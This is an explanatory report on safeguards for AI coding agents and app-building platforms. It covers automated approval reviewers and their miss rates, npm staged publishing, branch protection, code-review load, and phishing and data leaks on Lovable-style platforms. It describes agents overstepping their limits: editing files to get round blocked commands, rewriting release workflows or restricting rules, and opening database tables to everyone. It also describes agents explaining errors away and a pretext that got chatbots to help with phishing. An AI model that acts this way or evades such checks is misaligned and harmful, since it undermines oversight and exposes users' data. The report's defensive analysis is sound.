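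The 81% has two causes. More than a third of the 253 actions that Ji and colleagues examined were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode lets through without review. When an agent couldn't use the normal command for a job, it often edited a file to get the same result. The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and raising false alarms on 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they chose unusually ambiguous work, but real users often write vague requests too. The version they tested was from early 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the rules and the model behind them.

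#### Commands that hide their effects

Reviewers also miss dangers that the text of a command doesn't reveal. For example, many projects have a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds, but its effect depends on instructions stored in the project. It may delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of a sealed container and runs the command in that container with the network off. It then gives a reviewing model a short report on which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which addresses it tried to contact. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

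The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Approval system | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
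| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, a strict reviewer could prevent harm only by also refusing most harmless commands, because it could not tell them from their harmful twins. The comparison is less fair to auto mode than it looks, because the researchers extended an existing benchmark to include exactly the danger that Caper addresses, and they ran auto mode with a different agent and reviewing model from the ones Anthropic uses. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm followed in 19.7% of cases with no approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

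Caper adds only seconds per command, but it can't try out a release and then undo it. Restoring a snapshot on the company's machine won't remove a package that has reached npm. Caper could report that a command tried to contact npm, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether to allow it.

### Errors over 10,000 tool calls

Suppose that a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous, though the true number will depend on the work. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous calls, about 2 get through. If it raises false alarms on 0.4% of the other 9,990, it blocks about 40 harmless calls.

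The reviewer therefore blocks about 48 calls, of which only 8 are dangerous. A user who had to judge each block would find that five out of six were false alarms and might soon stop checking them. This is a good reason to let the agent respond to most blocks by trying a safer action.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's first stage alone would let through 0.7 dangerous calls and block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through roughly one more dangerous call but blocks about 810 fewer harmless ones. That is a good trade for commands an agent runs while debugging, but a poor one for uploads to npm, because a company makes few of them and can't take them back.

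The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If people were asked to approve every call and were as inattentive as the paid testers, they would let through 8 or 9 of the 10 dangerous calls. If they did as well as the non-programmers did with plain-language requests, they would let through about 4. A reviewer facing requests as vague as those of Ji and colleagues would let through about 8.

An agent may also try several versions of a dangerous command. If each had an independent 17% chance of passing, three attempts would give the agent a 43% chance of success. The attempts aren't independent, since the same model judges them all, but the calculation shows why both products intervene after repeated refusals.

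### How far to trust the comparison with people

Anthropic and OpenAI ran or commissioned most of the tests that favour their automated reviewers, and both benefit when customers let agents work for longer. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by claiming that business users who adopt it produce about 25% more pull requests.

The study of paid testers is the largest, but the testers weren't working on their own systems, and some may have assumed that nothing on a test machine was worth protecting. A programmer whose agent could damage an employer's customer database with one command has more reason to read the approval prompts. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. The study may also have made the automated reviewer's task easier, because the vendor inserted a dangerous command unrelated to the work, and the reviewer is meant to notice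 actions that the user didn't ask for. Overeager actions arise from the task itself, and auto mode caught 83% of those, not 89%.

Anthropic's comparison of real use has different problems. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had already flagged, from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

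Users chose the mode themselves, so those with riskier work may have kept manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, these attempts would add harmless sessions to auto mode's flagged total and make it look safer than it is. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag.

On his weblog, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, welcomed Anthropic's August results on prompt injection but wanted more independent confirmation. On approval more generally, auto mode did worse in independent tests than in Anthropic's own. But neither Ji and colleagues nor Wu, Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks to people. Nobody has yet shown whether an attentive programmer, working on a system they care about, does better than an automated reviewer.

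The vendors reply that automated reviewers should be compared with how users actually work, not with attentive programmers. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and that 62% of users have either worked without those checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with its protections off. For users like these, a reviewer that misses one in six dangerous actions is a large improvement.

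This is a convincing case for using an automated reviewer on everyday commands, where the alternative is often no check at all. It is much weaker for releases. A company publishes packages far less often than it runs shell commands, so a person can read each release request carefully. Neither vendor claims otherwise. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. OpenAI says Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions.

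### What a good approval request shows

In the running example, an ordinary prompt would show the programmer the command that uploads the package. A more useful one would show these facts:

- The agent wants to publish version 2.4.1 on npm, where anyone can install it.
- The package contains a diagnostic file that wasn't in the previous version.
- The company can't withdraw this version afterwards, because other packages depend on it.
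- The programmer asked for version 2.4.1, but nobody asked for the diagnostic file.

The programmer could spot the problem in seconds without reading any shell code. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend showing whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest a preview of the files and resources that an action will touch, but present the benefit as a hypothesis for others to test. The closest evidence on people is the experiment with plain-language requests, which didn't compare them with technical ones. Caper's results show that a report of effects helps a reviewing model, but this may not carry over to a tired human.

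The harness should gather these facts itself by listing the files in the finished package and comparing them with the last release. If the agent writes the description, it may leave out what it has misunderstood. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer because they can be persuasive, which is also a risk with human reviewers.

A request should also make clear what a "yes" covers. Salerno and colleagues warn product makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people often click "allow" because they are tired or late. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing. If repeated approvals do seem to reflect a preference, the harness could propose a narrow standing rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and let the user confirm it. For an action that is easy to reverse, a short countdown with a cancel button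 may be enough.

### Actions that should still go to a person

An automated reviewer is a sensible default for commands that stay within the project or that the company can repair. A person should decide on the few that put software in front of the public or can't be taken back:

- uploading a package to a public registry
- deploying to a live service, or merging a change that triggers a deployment
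- deleting or altering customer data
- changing permissions, security settings or the release pipeline
- sending the company's code or data to a new destination

Programmers seem to want roughly this division. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. The second preference fits Ji and colleagues' finding that auto mode scored worst on vague requests. When a request is vague, the agent should ask what the user meant before it proposes a command, because a prompt that offers only "allow" or "deny" can't clear up a misunderstanding.

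Claude Code lets a company enforce the division with ask rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, these rules take effect before the automated reviewer, so an upload can still trigger a prompt while the agent does everything else in auto mode. The running example would then produce three prompts, for the merge, the upload and the redeployment. The reviewer could handle the download of the outside component if the company accepts a little more risk.

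This arrangement needs someone at the keyboard. When Claude Code runs unattended in its manual mode, it denies any call that would need approval unless the company has connected another way to answer approval requests. An agent that fixes bugs overnight can therefore prepare version 2.4.1, but the upload has to wait until someone approves it in the release process.

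## Checks between finished code and public release

After an agent finishes a new version of a program, the code host, the release pipeline and the registry can each block it before it reaches the public, even if everyone at the company is asleep. These checks apply to the finished change rather than a single command. They run on other companies' servers, so they keep working when a user has switched off the harness's own protections.

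### Branches, pull requests and a second reviewer

A code host can protect the main branch by accepting changes to it only through pull requests. The company can then add conditions for merging, usually that the automated tests pass and that someone other than the author approves the change.

Agents create a loophole in the second condition. If an agent opens the pull request from its own account, the programmer who gave it the task can approve the change as though a colleague had written it, so one person controls both the change and its approval.

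GitHub closes this loophole for its Copilot cloud agent, along with several others:

- Only people who can already write to the repository can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else.
- The agent can push to a single branch.
- It opens pull requests as drafts. It can't mark them ready for review, approve them or merge them.
- The person who asked for a pull request can't approve it.
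- By default, automated jobs don't run on the agent's changes until a person with write access allows them.

Before it finishes, the agent also scans its code for security flaws and exposed passwords, checks new outside components against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, and gets a review from a second model. Repository administrators can turn these checks off to save time. GitHub also strips hidden text from bug reports before the agent reads them, but an instruction planted in visible text would still reach the agent.

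These limits cover only GitHub's own agent. A company whose programmers run Claude Code or Codex has to set up its own protection for the main branch and give the agent a credential that can't remove it. If the agent has its own account, requiring two approvals ensures that at least one comes from someone other than the person who requested the work.

### Holding the pipeline until someone has looked

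On GitHub, tests run inside workflows, which are automated jobs that may hold passwords and permission to change the repository. An agent that edits a test script or a workflow file controls how the job uses that access. If the tests run before review, the job may send a password elsewhere before a reviewer opens the pull request.

GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, whose code doesn't run until a person clicks a button to approve it. Until then, the agent can't find out whether its fix passes the tests. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* gives this delay as the reason for a March 2026 change that lets repository administrators allow workflows to run immediately. Approval remains the default. In its settings guide, GitHub warns that without approval, unreviewed code may "gain write access to your repository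 or access your GitHub Actions secrets".

Letting workflows run on an agent's changes before anyone has read them is reasonable for a repository that holds no secrets and whose workflows have read-only access. It is a bad choice where a workflow can publish packages, because the agent could rewrite that workflow and have it run without review.

### How npm separates uploading from releasing

Release pipelines used to store a long-lived npm token, and anyone who copied it could publish until somebody revoked it. GitHub, which owns npm, introduced an alternative called trusted publishing in July 2025, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). It works like this:

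1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the pipeline service issues a signed statement that identifies it. The format is a common standard called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
3. npm compares the statement with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm issues a token that works only for a short time.

The pipeline no longer stores a publishing token that an agent could find in a file. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, npm also publishes a signed record of where and how the pipeline built each public package that comes from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab. Users can use this record to check that version 2.4.1 came from the company's repository. They can't use it to judge the code's quality, and the identity check doesn't cover the contents of the workflow file, which an agent may have changed.

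Used alone, trusted publishing makes it easier for an agent to release software without a person, since a merge can start a workflow that publishes the package. With staged publishing, which npm launched in May 2026, the workflow instead uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it. The maintainer can download and inspect the package before approving or rejecting it. Approval requires a second factor (proof of identity beyond a password, such as a code from a phone).

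npm says automated releases used to skip the second authentication factor because pipelines had no convenient point for a person to enter a code. Staging holds a package in a queue until a person is available to complete that check. npm doesn't accept pipeline tokens for approval, so an agent that controls the pipeline can add packages to the queue but can't release them.

What an agent can do therefore depends on the credential it holds.

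| Credential | Can it stage a package? | Can it publish directly? |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline's short-lived token | Yes, if the company allows it | Only if the company allows it |
| Long-lived token that bypasses the second factor | Yes | Yes, if the package's settings allow it |
| Long-lived token without the bypass | Yes | Only with a second factor |
| A person's login session | Yes | Only with a second factor |

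Staging is optional, and npm warns that staging alone doesn't make an account more secure, because a bypass token can still publish directly. The company has to limit its pipeline to staging, set the package to refuse ordinary tokens, and delete any bypass tokens.

Defaults help newer projects more than older ones. A trusted publishing configuration created after 3 September 2026 can stage packages automatically, and the maintainer must choose separately whether it can also publish directly. Configurations from before 20 May 2026 still permit only direct publishing, so a company that set up its pipeline in 2025 and hasn't changed it since still publishes packages without staging them first.

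According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, the bypass tokens are due to lose the ability to publish directly around January 2027. After that, they will only be able to read private packages and stage new ones. GitHub had planned an earlier change, for August 2026, to stop these tokens from altering maintainers or trusted publishing settings. Without that change, an agent with such a token could rewrite the rules that restrict it. Companies will still be able to let their pipelines publish directly after January, so the change won't ensure that a person approves every release.

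### PyPI and Verdaccio

PyPI also offers trusted publishing. Its *Security model* warns that attackers can steal the short-lived tokens, and that someone who intercepts the pipeline's signed statement can generate new tokens until the statement expires. npm, by contrast, describes the tokens as impossible to extract or reuse. PyPI's description is safer to plan around, because a job has to hold a credential to use it.

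PyPI had no equivalent of npm's queue in May 2026, according to Private DevOps' guide *Adopting npm stage publish in CI*. A Python project can instead make its release pipeline wait for a person. But because the pipeline enforces this pause, and not the registry as on npm, anyone who takes the token out of the pipeline can avoid it.

Companies use Verdaccio, which is open-source software, to run their own registries for JavaScript packages. It also has staging, and Verdaccio's *Staged publishing* mentions developers who can submit a package but not publish it. That suits agents well, since an agent's account could be limited to proposing releases, whereas npm requires write access to the package even for staging. However, staging and the second factor are independent settings in Verdaccio. If a company turns on only staging, an agent that can use a maintainer's login might be able to approve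 its own package.

### Gradual rollout and rollback

The web service doesn't go through a registry, so the company needs another way to limit the damage from a bad release. In a gradual rollout, the host sends a small share of visitors, say 5%, to the new version while the rest stay on the old one. A bug that charges cards twice would then affect one customer in twenty. The company watches for errors and payment problems before raising the share.

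An agent can run the rollout, but the company should decide beforehand what error rate will stop it, because an agent trying to finish its task might otherwise explain the errors away. The company should also test restoring the old version, since this fails if the new version has reorganised the database into a form the old code can't read.

Packages have a rougher equivalent. An npm package carries tags that point to particular versions, and anyone who installs it without naming a version gets the one tagged "latest". The company could publish 2.4.1 under the tag "next", let volunteers try it, and move "latest" to it once they report no problems. If 2.4.1 later proves faulty, a maintainer can point "latest" back to the previous release, but people can still install 2.4.1 by its number. By default, a pipeline using trusted publishing can't move tags, so an agent in the pipeline can't reverse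 the maintainer's decision.

Users can also slow the spread of a bad release by delaying updates. Since July 2026, Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's outside components, has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it. GitHub expects the delay to give people time to notice malicious releases. Security updates skip the wait, which is sensible for urgent repairs but lets a faulty update spread faster.

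### Version 2.4.1 at each gate

The release of 2.4.1 could follow the steps that nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* describes for an open-source JavaScript library. A person starts a draft job, which works out the version number, writes the release notes, runs the full tests and stages the package. Checking the draft and publishing it are separate phases. The maintainer didn't want a pipeline job to sit idle until somebody approved it, because a draft can wait for weeks and idle jobs use computing time.

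| Gate | What the agent could do wrong | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Push an unfinished fix to the main version | The code host rejects the push |
| Pull request | Delete a failing test without mentioning it | The reviewer sees the deletion in the diff |
| Second reviewer | Open the request from its own account, so the programmer can approve it | The company requires two approvals |
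| Pipeline approval | Edit the release workflow so that it exposes a password | Somebody reads the edit before the workflow runs |
| Staging | Build the package with the planted diagnostic file inside | A maintainer compares its files with the previous release |
| Publishing | Try to approve the package with the pipeline's token | npm refuses the token |
| Rollout | Deploy a service that charges some cards twice | The company halts at 5% of visitors |
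| Rollback | Restore old code that can't read the new database | The company has tested the rollback beforehand |

The code host can refuse a push and npm can refuse a token even if nobody is paying attention, but the deleted test, the edited workflow and the diagnostic file get through unless a person reads what they are shown.

### Approvals without reading, first releases and new accounts

A second factor proves that a maintainer was present, but not that they opened the package. The approval fatigue that weakens permission prompts could easily affect releases too. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages after a single second-factor check, according to npm's *Staged publishing*. npm does ask maintainers to review every name and version first. Batches are convenient for a project that releases dozens of related packages together, but they leave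 less time to review each one.

npm also doesn't require a second person. Any maintainer with publishing access can approve a staged version, according to GitHub, and that includes the programmer who started the agent. The approval is worth less still if the phone app that generates the codes also runs on the programmer's computer, where the agent might be able to read them. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends approving from a trusted device.

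Maintainers can set up trusted publishing only for a package that already exists on npm, so someone has to make the first release another way, perhaps with the kind of token that trusted publishing was meant to replace. WordPress publishes its packages automatically every Monday, but according to its *Releasing packages*, the workflow can't publish a new package on its first run.

InfoQ's *npm stage available* (2026) reported in August that npm's staging queue didn't accept new packages. The queue now accepts them, but npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder under the package's name. Staging doesn't require a second authentication factor, so an agent could apparently claim a public name before anyone approves the package.

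None of this stops a person who opens a new account to publish a harmful package, because that person holds the account's second factor. npm does scan packages for malware before release, and maintainers can't approve a staged version until the scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Agents produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while reviewers had grown to 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review.

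| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Any AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

The share of pull requests that a human approved without comment stayed at about half. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and had unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in open-source projects had no review. That figure needs careful reading, because in the repositories where they could compare agents with people, 29% of agents' requests and 35% of people's went unreviewed. Their counts imply that a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. However, about a quarter of human comments on agents'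 work were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% on people's work.

Human reviewers check a smaller share of the work from the accounts that submit the most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines 42 accounts in open-source AI projects that had merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. The share of their work reviewed by humans fell below 30%, although it stayed nearer 40% in repositories that were active throughout. For ordinary contributors with no sign of AI use, it was about 80%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

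Requiring a person to merge code doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found review records on 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests and 5.4% of Codex's. GitHub requires a person to merge Copilot's pull requests, which may have raised Copilot's figure, but about half still had no recorded review. Some of those may never have been merged.

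AI reviewers haven't clearly reduced the workload of human reviewers. After projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) likewise found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more changes, although overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it.

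### Whether review catches faults in agents' code

AI reviewers find many serious flaws but miss many others. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight AI models on 265 past changes that had passed projects' own checks and introduced real vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Given each change and the surrounding code, the models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed 23. In 68% of the misses, the model raised a concern about a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A hurried maintainer could act on that explanation and leave the real flaw in place. The researchers didn't select the changes for being agent-written, so the rates may differ for agents' code.

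Studies of what happens after a merge disagree about whether agents' code is worse:

- Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, against 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents.
- Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 repositories until May 2026. Bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than people's.
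- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that caused them, and found agents responsible about as often as people or slightly less.
- He and colleagues saw no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, but they caution that this measure misses many defects.

More fixes don't necessarily mean more bugs, because a team with an agent may repair small faults that other teams leave alone. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent that did the work. Their data are from 2025, before the current models.

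The evidence that human review helps is weaker still. Xia and Miller found that the maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. But projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, and the six project characteristics they analyzed together explained only 6% of the variation. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers often merged security patches that contained familiar weaknesses while rejecting others over minor issues.

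A company can't read everything closely, so it has to choose what to review. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review. In the running example, changes to the release workflow, new outside components and the contents of the finished package deserve a person's time more than a reworded error message does. Bodkin et al. propose a stricter check, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a change to explain it without AI help and releases are put on hold if they can't. They designed this for AI laboratories, but a small company could adapt it by having the maintainer explain to a colleague what changed in 2.4.1 before approving the release.

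## Malicious and insecure apps on build-and-publish platforms

The company in the running example releases its software through a code host, a registry and a web host, each of which can refuse it. On a build-and-publish platform, one company does all of these jobs. The user describes an app in ordinary language, an agent writes it, and the platform puts it online at an address on its own domain. Lovable, Replit and Base44 work this way, as does v0, from the hosting company Vercel. Ganglani (2026) says in *Lovable AI Data Leak* that Lovable serves people with no technical training. A florist, for example, can get an online order form with a working database within minutes.

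A few years ago the florist would probably have hired a programmer, who might have asked who should be able to read the orders. The companies selling the hosting and the domain name would have asked for the florist's name and a payment. None of these checks was strict, but each gave someone outside the project a chance to notice a problem.

In *VibeScamming* (2025), the security company Guardio Labs tested whether AI services would help a beginner steal passwords through text messages and a fake login page. ChatGPT and Claude wrote some of the parts, but the beginner would still have needed a host for the page. Lovable put the page online without being asked. Sending the messages required a separate company, Twilio, which verifies its customers' identities. Guardio expected that Twilio would have suspended the account at once.

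Combining the jobs also has an advantage, because a build-and-publish platform has the request, the finished app and the account's history, and can take the app offline. In the running example, no single party sees the whole release.

### Phishing sites

Guardio ran its test in April 2025, using free accounts and the same scripted requests for each service. On a scale where 10 means highly resistant to abuse, ChatGPT scored 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8, according to The Hacker News' *Lovable AI Found Most Vulnerable to VibeScamming* (2025). Lovable put a copy of Microsoft's login page online at an address that closely resembled Microsoft's name, then at first declined to help collect the stolen passwords. The products have changed a great deal since the test.

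Criminals were already doing the same thing. The email security company Proofpoint reports in *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* that it had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links every month since February 2025. One campaign that February sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. In July, Bordjiba and De la Hoz (2025) reported in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* that criminals had used v0 to copy several brands' sign-in pages and had also hosted the stolen logos on Vercel's servers.

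Trend Micro published much smaller numbers that September: 52 sites on Vercel's domain, 43 on Lovable's and 3 on Netlify's. It counted only fake captcha pages, which ask visitors to prove they are human and then send them to a phishing site. One such page can serve a campaign of any size, so the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of victims. Vercel and Netlify also host ordinary websites, so attackers may have written some of the pages there without AI.

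Vercel restricted access to the sites that Okta had identified. Lovable removed several hundred phishing domains in the same week that Proofpoint reported its findings. Lovable had also introduced two protections in July 2025, one that checks requests as users type them and one that scans published projects daily. Despite these protections, Guardio was still able to create a malicious site without any warning, according to SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise*.

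In May 2026, the Israeli security company Red Access found dozens more phishing sites on Lovable's domain posing as companies such as Bank of America, FedEx and McDonald's. Lovable began to review and remove them, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. The problem persisted ten months after the new protections were introduced, but without a comparable count from 2025, it is unclear whether it had become rarer.

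### Apps that expose private data

Red Access looked mainly for accidental exposures. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify host apps on their own domains by default, so its researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms. Red Access reported finding more than 380,000 publicly accessible web assets, as summarised in The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026). Roughly 5,000 of these looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Axios described all 5,000 as containing sensitive corporate data, which seems to be a misreading.

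The exposed material included summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's customer service chats. According to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), a few apps would have let a visitor become an administrator and remove the other administrators.

The platforms replied that a public app is not in itself a breach. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said people choose whether their apps are public and can change the setting with one click. A spokesperson for Base44 compared a public app to any public webpage. Lovable and Base44 also complained that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44's parent company, Wix, suggested the data might be fake. Red Access answered that it had contacted the apparent owners of a few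 dozen apps, who confirmed that real data had been exposed. Journalists at WIRED verified that several apps were open but couldn't be certain the contents were genuine.

The platforms are right about most of the 380,000, because people usually publish websites for others to see. Their reply is much less convincing for patient records, which no hospital would knowingly publish. Red Access's researchers also said that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Users who never noticed that setting didn't really choose to make their apps public.

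An app that is meant to be public can also leak data. Anyone should be able to open the florist's order form, but only the florist should be able to read all the orders. Many AI-built apps keep their data in Supabase, a database service that a visitor's browser contacts directly. Access rules, known as row-level security, determine which records each visitor gets. If these rules are missing or too broad, anyone can read the orders, even though the form still works normally.

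Three security companies have recently measured such failures. Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026) reports on a study by UpGuard, and Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* adds how many websites UpGuard checked. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) covers an analysis that the Hamburg company Crissy Field did with the newspaper Handelsblatt. Symbiotic Security published its own figures in *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps*.

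| Study | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | 16,326 databases that anyone could read, 9,104 of them with personal data |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 that sent out database records without a login, 7,403 of them with email addresses |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 AI-built apps | 172 where anyone could delete records, 39 where anyone could read whole tables |

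Not all of Crissy Field's 24,664 cases are leaks, because a database may hold public information such as a restaurant's menu, and some of the email addresses were public contacts or test data. Ganglani reports that a classifier flagged about 4,000 apps as exposing sensitive data, which is probably a better estimate of the harmful cases in the sample. The flagged data included more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and a forum's 200,000 chat messages. The sample came from a public web archive and doesn't represent all Lovable apps. Crissy Field also sells security checks, so it has a commercial interest in the results. However, its researchers didn't download whole databases, so they may have missed some of the exposed data.

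UpGuard found a far lower share, about 5% of websites, partly because it requested only a table of users from each site. It blames apps built by coding agents, but its sample also includes hand-written sites, so the total doesn't show how much of the problem agents cause. Symbiotic found that four times as many apps let strangers delete data as let them read it, a danger that counts of leaks don't measure.

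Some exposures come from the platform rather than a user's settings. In July 2026, the CERT Coordination Center's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) warned of a flaw in Adalo, another app builder, that exposed user records in more than a million apps. The apps' makers could neither prevent nor fix it. Lovable, by contrast, holds its customers responsible for protecting their apps' data, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) notes that Lovable disputes a vulnerability report on those grounds.

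### Refusing the request

A platform can refuse a harmful request before its agent has written anything. Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026) prohibit fake login pages, impersonation for fraud and instructions for scams. Refusal stops users who openly ask for something harmful, but not those who give an innocent reason or split the project into harmless-looking requests. In Guardio's test, ChatGPT and Claude refused at first but gave some help after the testers claimed to be doing legitimate security work.

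People who ask for a phishing page sometimes have an innocent reason. Many companies train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails, and the exercise needs a convincing page. Lovable's rules allow educational material about security and clearly labelled fiction, but a label would spoil the test. If a platform refuses all such requests, trainers have to go elsewhere, which is a minor inconvenience if they can use a specialist service.

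Refusal could also prevent some accidents. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) bar customers on standard plans from providing health records covered by American privacy law, payment card data or government identifiers. The passport numbers that Crissy Field found suggest that some people don't know about this rule or ignore it. If the agent mentioned the rule when a user asked for a passport field, people who never read the terms would learn of it.

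### Scanning before publication

A scan of the finished app doesn't depend on what the user has admitted. Lovable automatically runs a quick scan when someone publishes, which checks for missing access rules, among other things. A more thorough "deep scan" runs only if the user starts it. Lovable warns that its scans can't guarantee security. Leaving the deep scan to the user works poorly on a platform for beginners, because someone who has never heard of access rules has little reason to look for a more thorough scan.

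A scanner can easily detect a missing rule, but detecting one that is too broad is harder because it requires knowing whether the florist's customers should see one another's orders. KIberblick recommends testing the app with an account that should have no rights. The platform's agent could do this itself before publication by creating two trial customers and checking that neither can open the other's order.

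Scans also raise false alarms about data that is meant to be public, such as a price list. A user who gets several of these may start to dismiss the warnings, much as programmers click through permission prompts.

Fraud is harder to scan for than missing rules. Trend Micro found that automated scanners often stop at a fake captcha and never reach the phishing page behind it. Lovable can avoid that trick on its own servers by reading the app's code instead of visiting the page. But in several campaigns Proofpoint reported, the Lovable page only forwarded visitors to a phishing site on another domain, so its code might contain little more than a captcha and a link. A scanner has to follow the link to find the phishing site, and the criminal can change where the link leads after publication. Lovable's daily scans of published projects may catch the change, though up to a day late.

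The counts from autumn 2026 show that many insecure apps were online despite these scans. To judge the scans, a buyer would need to know how many other insecure apps they stopped, which the counts don't include.

### Private by default

Private defaults protect people who don't know that a privacy setting exists. Free projects created on Lovable since December 2025 are private by default, according to Halborn's *Lovable data leak BOLA vulnerability and app security risks*. This limited the damage in April 2026, when a flaw on the platform exposed users' chats with the agent, but only in public projects. Such chats can contain passwords people pasted in while fixing errors.

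The change also makes it harder for criminals to copy phishing sites. Before it, anyone could copy and alter a site built with a free account, and Proofpoint found a fake UPS page that could be copied this way. Otherwise, private defaults do little against phishing, since a scammer will choose to publish.

Supabase's experience shows that a security default has to cover the method an agent uses. Its dashboard already turned on row-level security for new tables, but AI tools often created tables by another method that did not, according to Rankiteo's *16,000 Supabase Databases Exposed in Mass Misconfiguration Incident*. Since 30 October 2026, Supabase has kept new tables closed to outside requests until someone opens them. Existing tables keep their old access, so the change does not protect the apps that UpGuard and Crissy Field counted.

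An agent can also undo a safe default. If the florist complains that the order page is empty, the agent's quickest fix may be to open the table to everyone, and the florist would see only that the page now works. A private default adds one step for someone who wants a public page, so it burdens honest users less than the other safeguards do.

### Identity, payment and limits on new accounts

Under Lovable's terms, new customers may have to provide information such as an email address and a password. A platform could also require a payment card or proof of identity before it publishes a customer's app. A banned scammer would then need more time and money to return under another name, though a determined one could use a stolen card. These checks would not prevent accidental leaks.

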